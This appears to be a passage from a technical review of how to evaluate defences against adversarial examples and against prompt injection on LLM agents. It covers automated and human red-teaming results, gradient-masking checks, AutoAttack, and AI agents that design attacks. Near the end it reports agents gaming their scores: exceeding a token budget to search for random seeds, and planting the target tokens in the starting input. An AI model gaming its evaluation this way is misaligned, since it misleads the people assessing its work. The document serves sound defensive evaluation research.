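The reported success rate of over 90% against most defences does not hold for GPT-5 Mini, where attacks stayed below 90% against every defence. Some of the lower rates may reflect real protection, but each search was a single run of at most 800 queries, and the team expects that several parallel runs would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini. On Gemini, the PIGuard detector resisted attacks best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

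Adapting the attack to the MELON defence made it more effective. On a Llama model, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Giving the attacking model a full description of the defence raised the rate to 95%.

The researchers checked successful attacks by hand because an automatic score can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In one StruQ experiment, the attacking model learned to earn high scores by exploiting a language model's general tendency to repeat text, so those scores didn't measure the defence's robustness.

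The evaluation left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. An injected instruction can't change such a plan, so these attacks would fail in most of the chosen tasks. But the approach suits only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

### What the human testers add

The success rates above come from automated search. The evolutionary search and the competition overlapped on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of these, and at least one person succeeded on every one.

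This comparison favours the humans because it compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. These results suggest that a skilled person roughly matched the search, while a large group found weaknesses that one run missed.

The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of robustness, because participants differed in skill and effort and some submitted many similar attempts. On one Gemini model, 23.8% of submissions got past PromptGuard, while 9.3% succeeded with no defence. The detector is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

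In a later test of this kind, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition on prompt injection. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes for AI testing.

### One attempt or fifteen

Many tests give the attacker one attempt per task. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an attacking language model read the defender's responses and try again in each of 21 scenarios. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% on the first attempt and between 8.3% and 19.0% within 15 rounds.

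The defending model kept no memory between rounds, so earlier attempts could not affect its later responses. Repetition alone could explain much of the increase. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time. Isolating the effect of learning would require a comparison with 15 attempts chosen without using the defender's responses. Either way, the success rate for a single attempt understates how often an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly.

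Average attack success rates can also hide specific weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Three different attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

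A large collection of attacks may contain only a few different ideas. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that only needs to query its target. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at three universities compared PISmith with a similar tool, RL-Hammer. Against a small model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

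The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried three new attacks. The most effective attack succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks after training on the larger collection and on 11 after training on the smaller one. The researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The difference of eight tasks could partly be due to chance, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

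Their explanation is that a tool that finds one trick tends to reuse it on every task. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool met this requirement with superficial changes, such as changes in capitalisation. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another attack tool, instead reports the variety of techniques as a result, alongside the success rate.

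Attacks collected in competitions also repeat techniques. The cloud company Lambda helped run a contest between attacking and defending agents. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 successful attacks. A "substantial group" of them used the same few forms of persuasion in unrelated applications. A defence that blocks thousands of attacks may have stopped only a handful of techniques, so an evaluator should count techniques as well as attacks.

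The university researchers also built a tool that gives extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before, and trained agents on the results. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against these agents in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

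## Tell a strong defence from a failed attack

When an attack stops finding adversarial inputs, the evaluator has to decide whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Most checks test whether the attack gives a known result under conditions where any competent attack must, such as an unlimited budget. Others examine how the search behaved before it failed.

### Checks in order of cost

Comparing a new defence's accuracy with that of the best known defences takes only some reading. Carlini and colleagues advise using the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each known defence, so if a later attack cut one from 99% to 80%, the figure to compare with is 80%. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran AutoAttack on eight CIFAR-10 defences from 2019 and 2020 that showed no sign of gradient masking. They kept between 42.5% and 61.5% accuracy at 8/255. A defence from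 that time with 85% would have needed a very good explanation. Real progress would also produce a surprisingly high figure, so such a figure is only a reason to run the other checks.

Plotting the loss curve also takes almost no extra compute, because the attack already computes its objective at every step. The curve should mostly rise and then level off. If it is flat from the start, the gradient is probably zero. Wild jumps suggest a noisy gradient or steps that are too large, and a curve that is still rising at the end means the attack stopped too early. A smooth curve doesn't show that the objective is the right one. The training loss of the Max-Mahalanobis network, for example, can rise steadily while the classification becomes more secure.

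PGD should also reduce accuracy more than the one-step fast gradient sign method does. Gomes tested a network trained on one-step examples with a budget of 16/255. The network classified 71% of unaltered images correctly, 77% after a one-step attack at 8/255 and 88.5% after one at 16/255, so the one-step attack was correcting the network's mistakes. PGD reduced accuracy to 0%.

One more run of the same attack, with a very large budget, can reveal that the attack is failing. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image uniform grey, so a working attack should leave accuracy at 10% or less with ten equally common classes. The 40% reported for a defence based on error-correcting codes is far above that limit, so the attack failed. With no limit on the budget, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to zero. An attack that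 passes this check can still be weak at smaller budgets. Unlimited PGD reduced the accuracy of a defence called Feature Scatter to 0%, but at a budget of 8/255, PGD left accuracy at 67.5%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39%.

Running the attack at several budgets gives a curve of accuracy against budget. If the curve rises, as it did for one of the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues tested, the attack has failed. A curve that falls very slowly is also suspicious. When Gomes doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, PGD lowered the accuracy of the eight defences above by 26 to 34 points, but lowered Feature Scatter's by only 6. No rule sets how steep the curve should be, so a slow fall is a reason to run more tests but doesn't prove a fault.

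Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps until the success rate stops changing, and trying at least ten random starting points. With perturbations of up to 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but the paper mentions a case that needed a million. A stable success rate shows that more steps or restarts of the same attack won't help. It is little evidence about whether a different attack would succeed, because an attack with a zero gradient has a stable success rate from the first step.

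A random noise attack uses no gradient or objective. The evaluator draws at least 10,000 random changes per image and checks whether any causes an error. If one does on an image where PGD failed, PGD needs repair. The evaluator learns almost nothing from finding no errors, because adversarial inputs can be extremely rare among the permitted ones. If one in a billion permitted changes causes an error, a million draws have only a 0.1% chance of finding one.

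Gradient-free attacks usually take more computation than any other check and can need over 100,000 queries per image. An attacker who has the gradient can also run any attack that ignores it, so a gradient-free attack should rarely succeed where the gradient-based one fails. The comparison has to be made image by image. A gradient-free attack that shares PGD's objective can't reveal that the objective is bad, but a decision-based attack can.

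Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found a fault this way in a popular kind of adversarial training. TRADES trains a network to classify ordinary images correctly and to give similar outputs for an image and its altered version. Two training runs on CIFAR-100 had identical settings and differed only in their random seed:

| | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square (gradient-free) | AutoAttack |
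|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Faulty run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Anyone who chose between the two networks by their accuracy under PGD would have picked the faulty one, which is about half as robust as the other. Li and colleagues count a network as faulty if its accuracy is at least 8 percentage points lower under Square than under PGD. Seven of ten runs at these settings had the fault, but none of ten did when the batch size was 512 instead of 256.

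*Keep It Real* (2025) applies the same reasoning to two defences that clean images by compressing them. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compression, but its accuracy collapsed under gradient-free attacks and BPDA. The other kept most of its accuracy, and PGD with exact gradients was the strongest or nearly the strongest attack on it, as expected without masking. But at 16/255 BPDA sometimes did better, so the exact gradients were probably less useful there.

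Designers easily read too much into similar success rates for gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, which two weak attacks would also produce. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* reports such rates and concludes that the detector has "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking", but its two gradient-free attacks were limited to 5,000 and 3,000 queries.

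### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) turned several of these checks into automatic tests in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Each test detects a particular failure and comes with a remedy for it. Their attacks minimise a loss, so a lower loss is better for the attacker.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the input is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
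| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient (EOT) |
| 3. Silent success | The search found an adversarial input but returned a later one that fails | Return the best input found |
| 4. Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
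| 5. Transfer failure | The input fools the simplified model used in the search but not the real defence | Include the missing parts in the attack |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the objective |

For indicator 4, suppose the best loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 during the attack and is 1.2 ten steps before the end. The last ten steps account for 0.2 of the total fall of 4.0, or 5%, so the indicator triggers.

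The evaluator computes indicators 1 and 2 on a few inputs before the main attack, because an attack with useless gradients would waste time. The evaluator computes indicators 3 to 5 after the attack. If these show no problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the attack on a few inputs without a limit.

Indicator 3 detects a plain programming error in which the attack returns the last input of its search even if an earlier one succeeded. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four widely used Python libraries.

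They then re-tested seven defences on 100 inputs each:

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 4, 6 | 77% | 1% |
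| JPEG compression | 5 | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 4, 6 | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered for an undefended network, which had 0% accuracy under PGD, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. The team already knew that most of the seven original evaluations were wrong, so the results show that the indicators can explain known failures, but not how often they would detect unknown ones.

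The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered indicators 4 and 6 on some images, which suggested that the measured robust accuracy of 9% was too high. An earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which averaged across ten times as many random perturbations per step, had left at most 0.16%.

Indicator 6 is harder to interpret. It triggered for all six recent robust image classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested, and they call those evaluations unreliable. Pintor's unlimited attacks failed for three or four of ten images on one of the six, a model by Carmon and colleagues, but Gomes's unlimited PGD reduced that model's accuracy to 0%. The indicator therefore seems to depend on how the evaluator runs the unlimited attack. When it triggers, the attack has got stuck somewhere, but the accuracy measured at 8/255 may still be nearly right.

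### A task with a known answer

The indicators look for signs of known faults. A more direct test is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on models that are known to be weak, but an attack may work on those and fail on the defence in question. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, therefore plant an adversarial input in the defended model itself. For each test image, they do the following:

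1. Draw 999 random points inside the budget and one at a corner, where every pixel value changes by the full amount.
2. Run these points and the original image through the defended network and record the features just before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes that separates the corner point from all the others. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the original image. The corner point guarantees that an adversarial input exists.
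5. Try random points as well, to find out how easy the task is.

The test also scales the new layer's outputs to the range of the original logits, so that an attack that fails because of very large logits will fail the test too. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. A high score is weak evidence that the attack works well if random points score almost as high.

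The evaluator can make the task harder by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the corner point. For one defence, this lowered the scores of two attacks that had reduced the original model's accuracy to 32.3% and 8.2%. A third attack, which had reduced it to 0.7%, kept a perfect score. The test thus distinguished the best attack from the weaker ones without using their results on the original task.

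For a defence with a detector, the attack must pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, it must find a planted input that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything in the new task, so the inverted version requires the attack to find an adversarial input that the detector rejects.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, all with evaluations that turned out to be weak. It would have caught eleven of them, or 85%. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven:

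- The attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. Its code let some of the network's internal averages keep changing during the attack. With these fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the score was 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.
- The attack on the detector ML-LOO scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because it ignored the detector. A new attack that also matched the features of a genuine image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

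Two weak evaluations passed the test. The first was of EMPIR, the ensemble with different numerical precisions. Its attack pushed images away from the class the model predicted instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected an error. The test did not reveal this mistake because the planted model always starts with the right answer. The second was of Feature Scatter, where the test was too easy, since random points alone succeeded more than 75% of the time. A better warning was that Feature Scatter's accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew.

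A low score means that the attack can't support a claim of robustness, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95 although they had broken the defences they targeted, which suggests that even better attacks exist.

The new last layer limits what the test can detect. With only two classes, the attack can't choose the wrong target, and the cross-entropy value always determines whether the input is misclassified. If a defence uses dummy classes, replacing the last layer would remove them. The evaluator has to rebuild any unusual decision rule in the new task, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for the Max-Mahalanobis network and the error-correcting codes.

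Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant their test cases during training by relabelling 1% of the training images, mostly ones close to a class boundary, with their most likely wrong class. After training, they search for a small change to each planted image that makes the network return the original class. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the search succeeded for 91.1% of the planted images whose false label the network had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of normal images.

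The planted images have false labels and are unusually easy to change, so the gap doesn't show that 36.8% is too low. A failed search doesn't prove that the attack is weak either, since there may be no suitable change within the budget. Jung and Szyller's method is useful for finding a defence's weakest points, which don't show up in an average over all images.

Known answers also help test the attack's code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scores attacks by how close they come to the best result of any tested attack across a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 attacks and found five programming errors. Before trusting an attack from a library, an evaluator can run it on a public model and check that it reproduces the best published result.

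### Gradient masking on a scale

Most of the checks so far give a yes or no. Gomes tried to measure how severe gradient masking is, using five quantities that take less computation than a strong attack. The two that worked best compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 0 if they are unrelated. One compares the change made by a single gradient step with PGD's final perturbation. The other compares PGD's perturbations at successive steps. Low values mean that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the direction the attack should take.

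| CIFAR-10 network | Similarity of one step and PGD | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD, 8/255 | 0.72 | 35% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 71.5% | 39% |
| Gradient clipping in training | 0.12 | 54% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with one step, 16/255 | 0.07 | 77% | 0% |
| No defence | 0.06 | 43% | 0% |

The undefended network has the lowest similarity, even though PGD breaks it easily. The measure therefore can't distinguish a masked network from an ordinary one, and is informative only for a network that appears robust. Gomes also found that the values depend on the architecture, so the evaluator needs a robust network with the same architecture for comparison.

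Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, to detect the fault in TRADES during training:

FOSC(xₖ) = max over permitted x′ of (x′ − xₖ) · ∇L(xₖ)

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise if the gradient at the attack's current input stayed the same throughout the allowed range. Suppose an image has two pixels, the attack can change each by up to 8, and the loss gradient is 0.5 for the first pixel and −0.2 for the second. If the attack has raised both by 8, changing the first pixel can't increase the estimated loss any further. Moving the second from +8 to −8 would add 16 × 0.2 = 3.2, so FOSC is 3.2. With the same gradient, FOSC would be zero if the attack had lowered the second pixel by 8 instead. In the faulty runs, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD hardly changed.

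If the gradient is zero, FOSC is also zero, so an attack that never moved appears to have converged perfectly. The evaluator therefore has to check the size of the gradient too.

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes an image defence, checks its gradients and takes the results as evidence against masking. The typical gradient had a length of 1.67, and the slopes it implied closely matched finite differences over distances of up to 0.01. But an attack that may change every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 can move the image a distance of about 12, more than a thousand times as far. The check shows that the software computes local slopes correctly. The network with k-Winners-Take-All layers also had correct local slopes, but they were useless a short distance away.

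Newer work combines several measures. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) measures how much the gradient's size and direction vary around an input, and tracks the gradient's size during the attack. *Auto-ART* uses FOSC in an automatic screening step and reports that 92% of the set-ups it flagged did have gradient masking. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed.

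### Reading a table of results

The following results are invented. The defence is a CIFAR-10 classifier, the test set has 1,000 images, and the budget is 8/255 unless the table gives another.

| Test | Accuracy | Warning sign | Likely fault | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91% | none | | |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63% | none by itself | | |
| One gradient step | 58% | Lower than with PGD | Steps too large, or a gradient that soon misleads | Plot the loss, try smaller steps, keep the best input |
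| PGD, 200 steps | 54% | Still falling | Too few steps | Double the steps until accuracy is stable, add ten starts |
| PGD, 20 steps, 16/255 | 66% | Higher than at 8/255 | Failed search or inconsistent objective | Start from the successful inputs at 8/255 |
| PGD, 20 steps, 128/255 | 31% | Above 10% | Zero gradient or wrong objective | Measure the gradient, try the margin loss |
| 10,000 random changes | 86% | Succeed on 30 images where PGD failed | Gradient masking | Plot the loss around those images |
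| Square | 47% | Succeeds on 230 images where PGD failed | Gradient masking | Look for layers that jump, round or draw random numbers |

The accuracy is already at most 40%, not 63%. PGD with 20 steps left 630 images, and Square succeeds on 230 of those.

Several warning signs probably have the same cause, so the evaluator shouldn't repair them one at a time. The evaluator should fix the gradient first, because extra attack steps don't help without a useful gradient. Suppose the gradient is exactly zero on four of ten images, and the code contains a layer that rounds its input. The evaluator applies BPDA to that layer and runs PGD for 200 steps, which lowers accuracy to 31%.

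The evaluator then has to run all the checks again. Accuracy is still 31% after 400 steps, and falls to 7% at 16/255 and 0% at 128/255. Square succeeds on only four images where PGD fails. These results no longer point to a fault, but accuracy might still fall to 24% if the evaluator replaces cross-entropy with the margin loss.

### When every check passes

This can happen because most of the checks test the attack's search rather than its objective. For the classifiers with dummy classes, AutoAttack overstated robustness by up to 29 points although it includes a gradient-free search. Even a suitable objective can have a poor gradient if one of its terms is much steeper than the others and dominates every step. According to *Auto-ART*, an attack by Guo and colleagues that deals with this problem beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

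Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, deliberately built networks with hidden adversarial inputs. One part of the training loss makes the network misclassify a chosen input near each original, but only by a small margin, because a large margin makes the input easier to find. The other part is adversarial training, which makes the network resist attacks everywhere else. The team then removed every case in which a stronger attack found an adversarial input. This left 26 networks with 206 known adversarial inputs that strong attacks had missed.

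Such networks are contrived, and the weaknesses of an ordinary defence are probably easier to find. But they prove that a network can withstand strong attacks even when an adversarial input exists within the budget.

A proof that a network is robust can be wrong if the verifier, the program that produced it, contains an error. To test verifiers, Zhou and colleagues built cases with known adversarial inputs, so any verifier that declares one of them safe must contain an error. They found such errors in three leading verifiers. The field's annual competition has adopted the idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of problems that all had an adversarial input, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) added a second type of network.

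Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. Some of the strongest defences, including Mądry's adversarial training, don't satisfy every item, and a useless defence could satisfy them all. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of error but can't show that a program is free of errors. Once the checks pass, the best use of the evaluator's time is to return to the defence's decision rule and try an objective that no earlier attack used.

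## Decide what to leave to standard tools and AI agents

After breaking thirteen defences by hand, Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They sorted their methods into six themes, such as attacking the whole defence or finding a consistent objective, and even the most common applied to only seven defences. Later work has still found no fixed attack that suits every defence, but programs and AI agents can now do some of the adapting.

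### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in the same year. It runs four attacks and combines their results image by image:

- APGD with cross-entropy as the objective
- APGD with a rescaled margin, run once for each of the nine strongest wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also once for each of nine wrong classes
- Square, the gradient-free search, with 5,000 queries

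The user has nothing to tune, because the settings are the same for every model and APGD adjusts its own step size. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, APGD starts with a step size of 16/255, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. After step 22, if fewer than 75% of the steps raised the objective or the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best input so far. It repeats this check after steps 41, 57, 70 and so on, at shrinking intervals, so the search explores widely at first and later refines the best input it has found.

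The rescaled margin is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(x, y) = ( max over i ≠ y of z(i) − z(y) ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph, with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the ratio is (2 − 4)/(4 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying every logit by 100 does not change it. For the altered photograph, with logits of 2.5, 3 and 0, the ratio is 0.17. A positive ratio means that the model has misclassified the image.

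Across 43 models with a limit on the change per pixel, the choice of objective mattered more than the improved search. Switching from cross-entropy to the ratio lowered the average accuracy under APGD from 54.0% to 48.5%. Using APGD instead of the best fixed-step version of PGD lowered it by 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 with the ratio. The plain margin did nearly as well as the ratio on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

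AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of 48 of 49 published deterministic models below what their designers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a much more computationally heavy attack with 180 restarts.

One of the 49 models, the Max-Mahalanobis defence from Pang and colleagues, is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Tramèr's claim. The defence had seemed to need a specially built attack, but AutoAttack broke it without using any information about the training loss or the class centres. The model's accuracy was 89.5% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 0% under FAB and under APGD with the ratio loss.

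AutoAttack was less successful on k-Winners-Take-All. It reduced one network's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for this defence reduced a similar network's accuracy to almost zero.

### RobustBench and the defences it leaves out

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard. They test submitted models themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. An earlier leaderboard had depended on outsiders to contribute attacks, but too few did. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

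RobustBench excludes three types of defence that tend to stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust:

- Defences with zero gradients, such as those that round their inputs. They need BPDA, which is hard to standardise.
- Defences that draw random numbers.
- Defences that solve an optimisation problem for each input before answering, as some test-time adaptive defences do. Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive.

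AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences that averages 20 gradients per step. It lowered the reported accuracy in all nine cases that Croce and Hein tested, and by more than 10 points in seven. RobustBench still leaves these defences out because averaging isn't always enough. A randomised model can also give different answers to the same input, so robust accuracy needs another definition.

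AutoAttack therefore has a good record on the leaderboard partly because the leaderboard excludes defences on which AutoAttack would probably do badly. It can fail even on defences that meet all three conditions, such as networks with dummy classes, whose robustness it greatly overstated. It is also unsuitable for most malware and phishing detectors, because the targeted version of the ratio needs at least four logits and these detectors often have two.

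AutoAttack warns the user if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose accuracy Square lowered by more than 10 points. They then restarted Square 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The warning therefore correctly indicated that 18.5% was too high, but somebody still had to strengthen the attack, and even 7.4% was probably an overestimate.

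The leaderboard has a separate column for the best result from any attack. For the leading CIFAR-10 model of early 2021, an additional multi-targeted attack lowered accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%. On ordinary adversarially trained networks like this one, a specialist could add very little to AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a "minimal test" for new defences rather than the ultimate attack. RobustBench's maintainers ask outsiders to submit attacks, partly to discourage designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

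### Searching among known repairs

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that automates some of the work of adapting an attack to a defence. It searches over combinations of building blocks from earlier attacks and can, for example, apply BPDA or remove a redundant softmax. In tests on 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and its attacks on the other 14 were about as strong or stronger.

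This shows that adaptation doesn't always need a person. But the search can only combine repairs that someone has put on its list, and a defence with a new decision rule may need an objective that isn't on the list.

### Agents that attack published defences

An AI agent built on a language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack, so it doesn't depend on such a list. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do this. The agent gets the defence's source code, a working function that runs the defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images within the budget, and may use any method and any amount of computing.

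The benchmark has two parts. The first contains 24 published defences that a Google self-study course had rewritten to make them easy to analyse. The second contains 51 implementations from real research projects. For this part, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. They could get only 46 to run, mostly because the others needed outdated software or lacked instructions.

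An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its value on unaltered images. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these success rates, apart from those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which come from the preprint:

| Agent | Course defences | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
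| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the defences from real research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than 3.5 Sonnet on the course defences but better on the research code. An agent's results on clean examples are therefore a poor predictor of how useful it will be in a real evaluation.

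In the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned 31 of the 51 research defences into a function that takes an image and returns class scores. It obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and a PGD attack on 11. Most failures at the gradient stage involved a layer without a simple derivative. In one case the agent wrote a substitute that returned the sum of the pixels, whose gradient gave the attack no useful direction. The agent never found the right repair when a gradient existed but was misleading. None of the agents tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

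Some of these failures had little to do with understanding robustness, and a person could prevent them by updating the code first. The scoring rule also understates what an agent can do. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network classifies 87.14% of unaltered images correctly, so an attack would have to reduce its accuracy to less than half that, or 43.57%. AutoAttack reduces it to 44.04%. An agent that matched AutoAttack on this network would therefore count as failing, although its result would be close to the best anyone has achieved. The benchmark includes at least one defence of this type, so even a perfect attacker may be unable to score 100%.

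A successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken either. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings. Some agents' training data may also have included published attacks on these defences. This probably had little effect, since giving an agent the attack paper didn't improve its results much.

All these figures date from 2025, and the benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have become much better at related work since then. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as a "step-change" in turning software flaws into working attacks. The 37% is probably too low for current agents, but nobody appears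 to have published a newer figure for this task.

### Agents that design attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), a more recent study of language models, a coding agent started with the code and results of more than 30 published attacks. It wrote a new variant, tested it with a fixed amount of compute, looked at the result and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

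The best algorithms beat every published one against two models. One was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, which is trained to ignore injected instructions. The other was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that decides whether a message is safe.

| Target | Test cases | Best earlier method | Best agent-designed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 50 | 82% | 100% |
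| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40 | 48% | 80% |

The comparison on SecAlign was demanding because a conventional tuning program had first spent 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. An article on the first version of the study, *AI Agent Research*, reports a success rate of only 56% for the best existing attack. The agents' lead shrank from 44 points in that version to 18 in the revised paper. On the safeguard model, a separate run of the agent produced a different algorithm that succeeded 75% of the time, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky run.

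The agents had never worked on SecAlign. They developed these algorithms on three unrelated models by trying to make them produce random tokens. Like the checkpoint attack, the algorithms kept the ordinary output objective and only searched for better values of it.

The SecAlign test is evidence that agents can improve a search, but it didn't examine whether they can find and replace a faulty objective. It also favoured the attacker, who had the model's weights and only needed the model to print one fixed word.

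The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. On one model, Opus 4.6 reduced the objective to 0.12 with the full library of attacks, but only to 2.12 when it started with GCG alone and had to look for other methods online. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known techniques, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. This limitation matters less because Tramèr and colleagues also needed only known techniques.

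Some agents improved their scores without improving the attack. Late in one run, Opus 4.6 exceeded the token budget and searched for favourable random seeds. Its training score improved greatly, but its results on new examples did not. An agent using GPT-5.5 found that it could place the wanted tokens in its starting input. The resulting algorithm had the best score in that comparison but did worse than the tuned earlier methods on SecAlign.

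*Claudini* recommends attacks designed by agents as the minimum test for any new defence. That is reasonable when the evaluator has the defence's weights, because the cost of running the agents is now modest compared with that of an expert's time. Withstanding these attacks still isn't conclusive evidence of robustness, for the same reason that passing AutoAttack isn't.

### Dividing the work

An evaluator can leave most of the attack to AutoAttack if the defence is a deterministic image classifier that has useful gradients and predicts the class with the largest of at least four logits. AutoAttack should run first on such models because it needs no tuning, often exposes a weak defence immediately, and gives results that are easy to compare with published ones.

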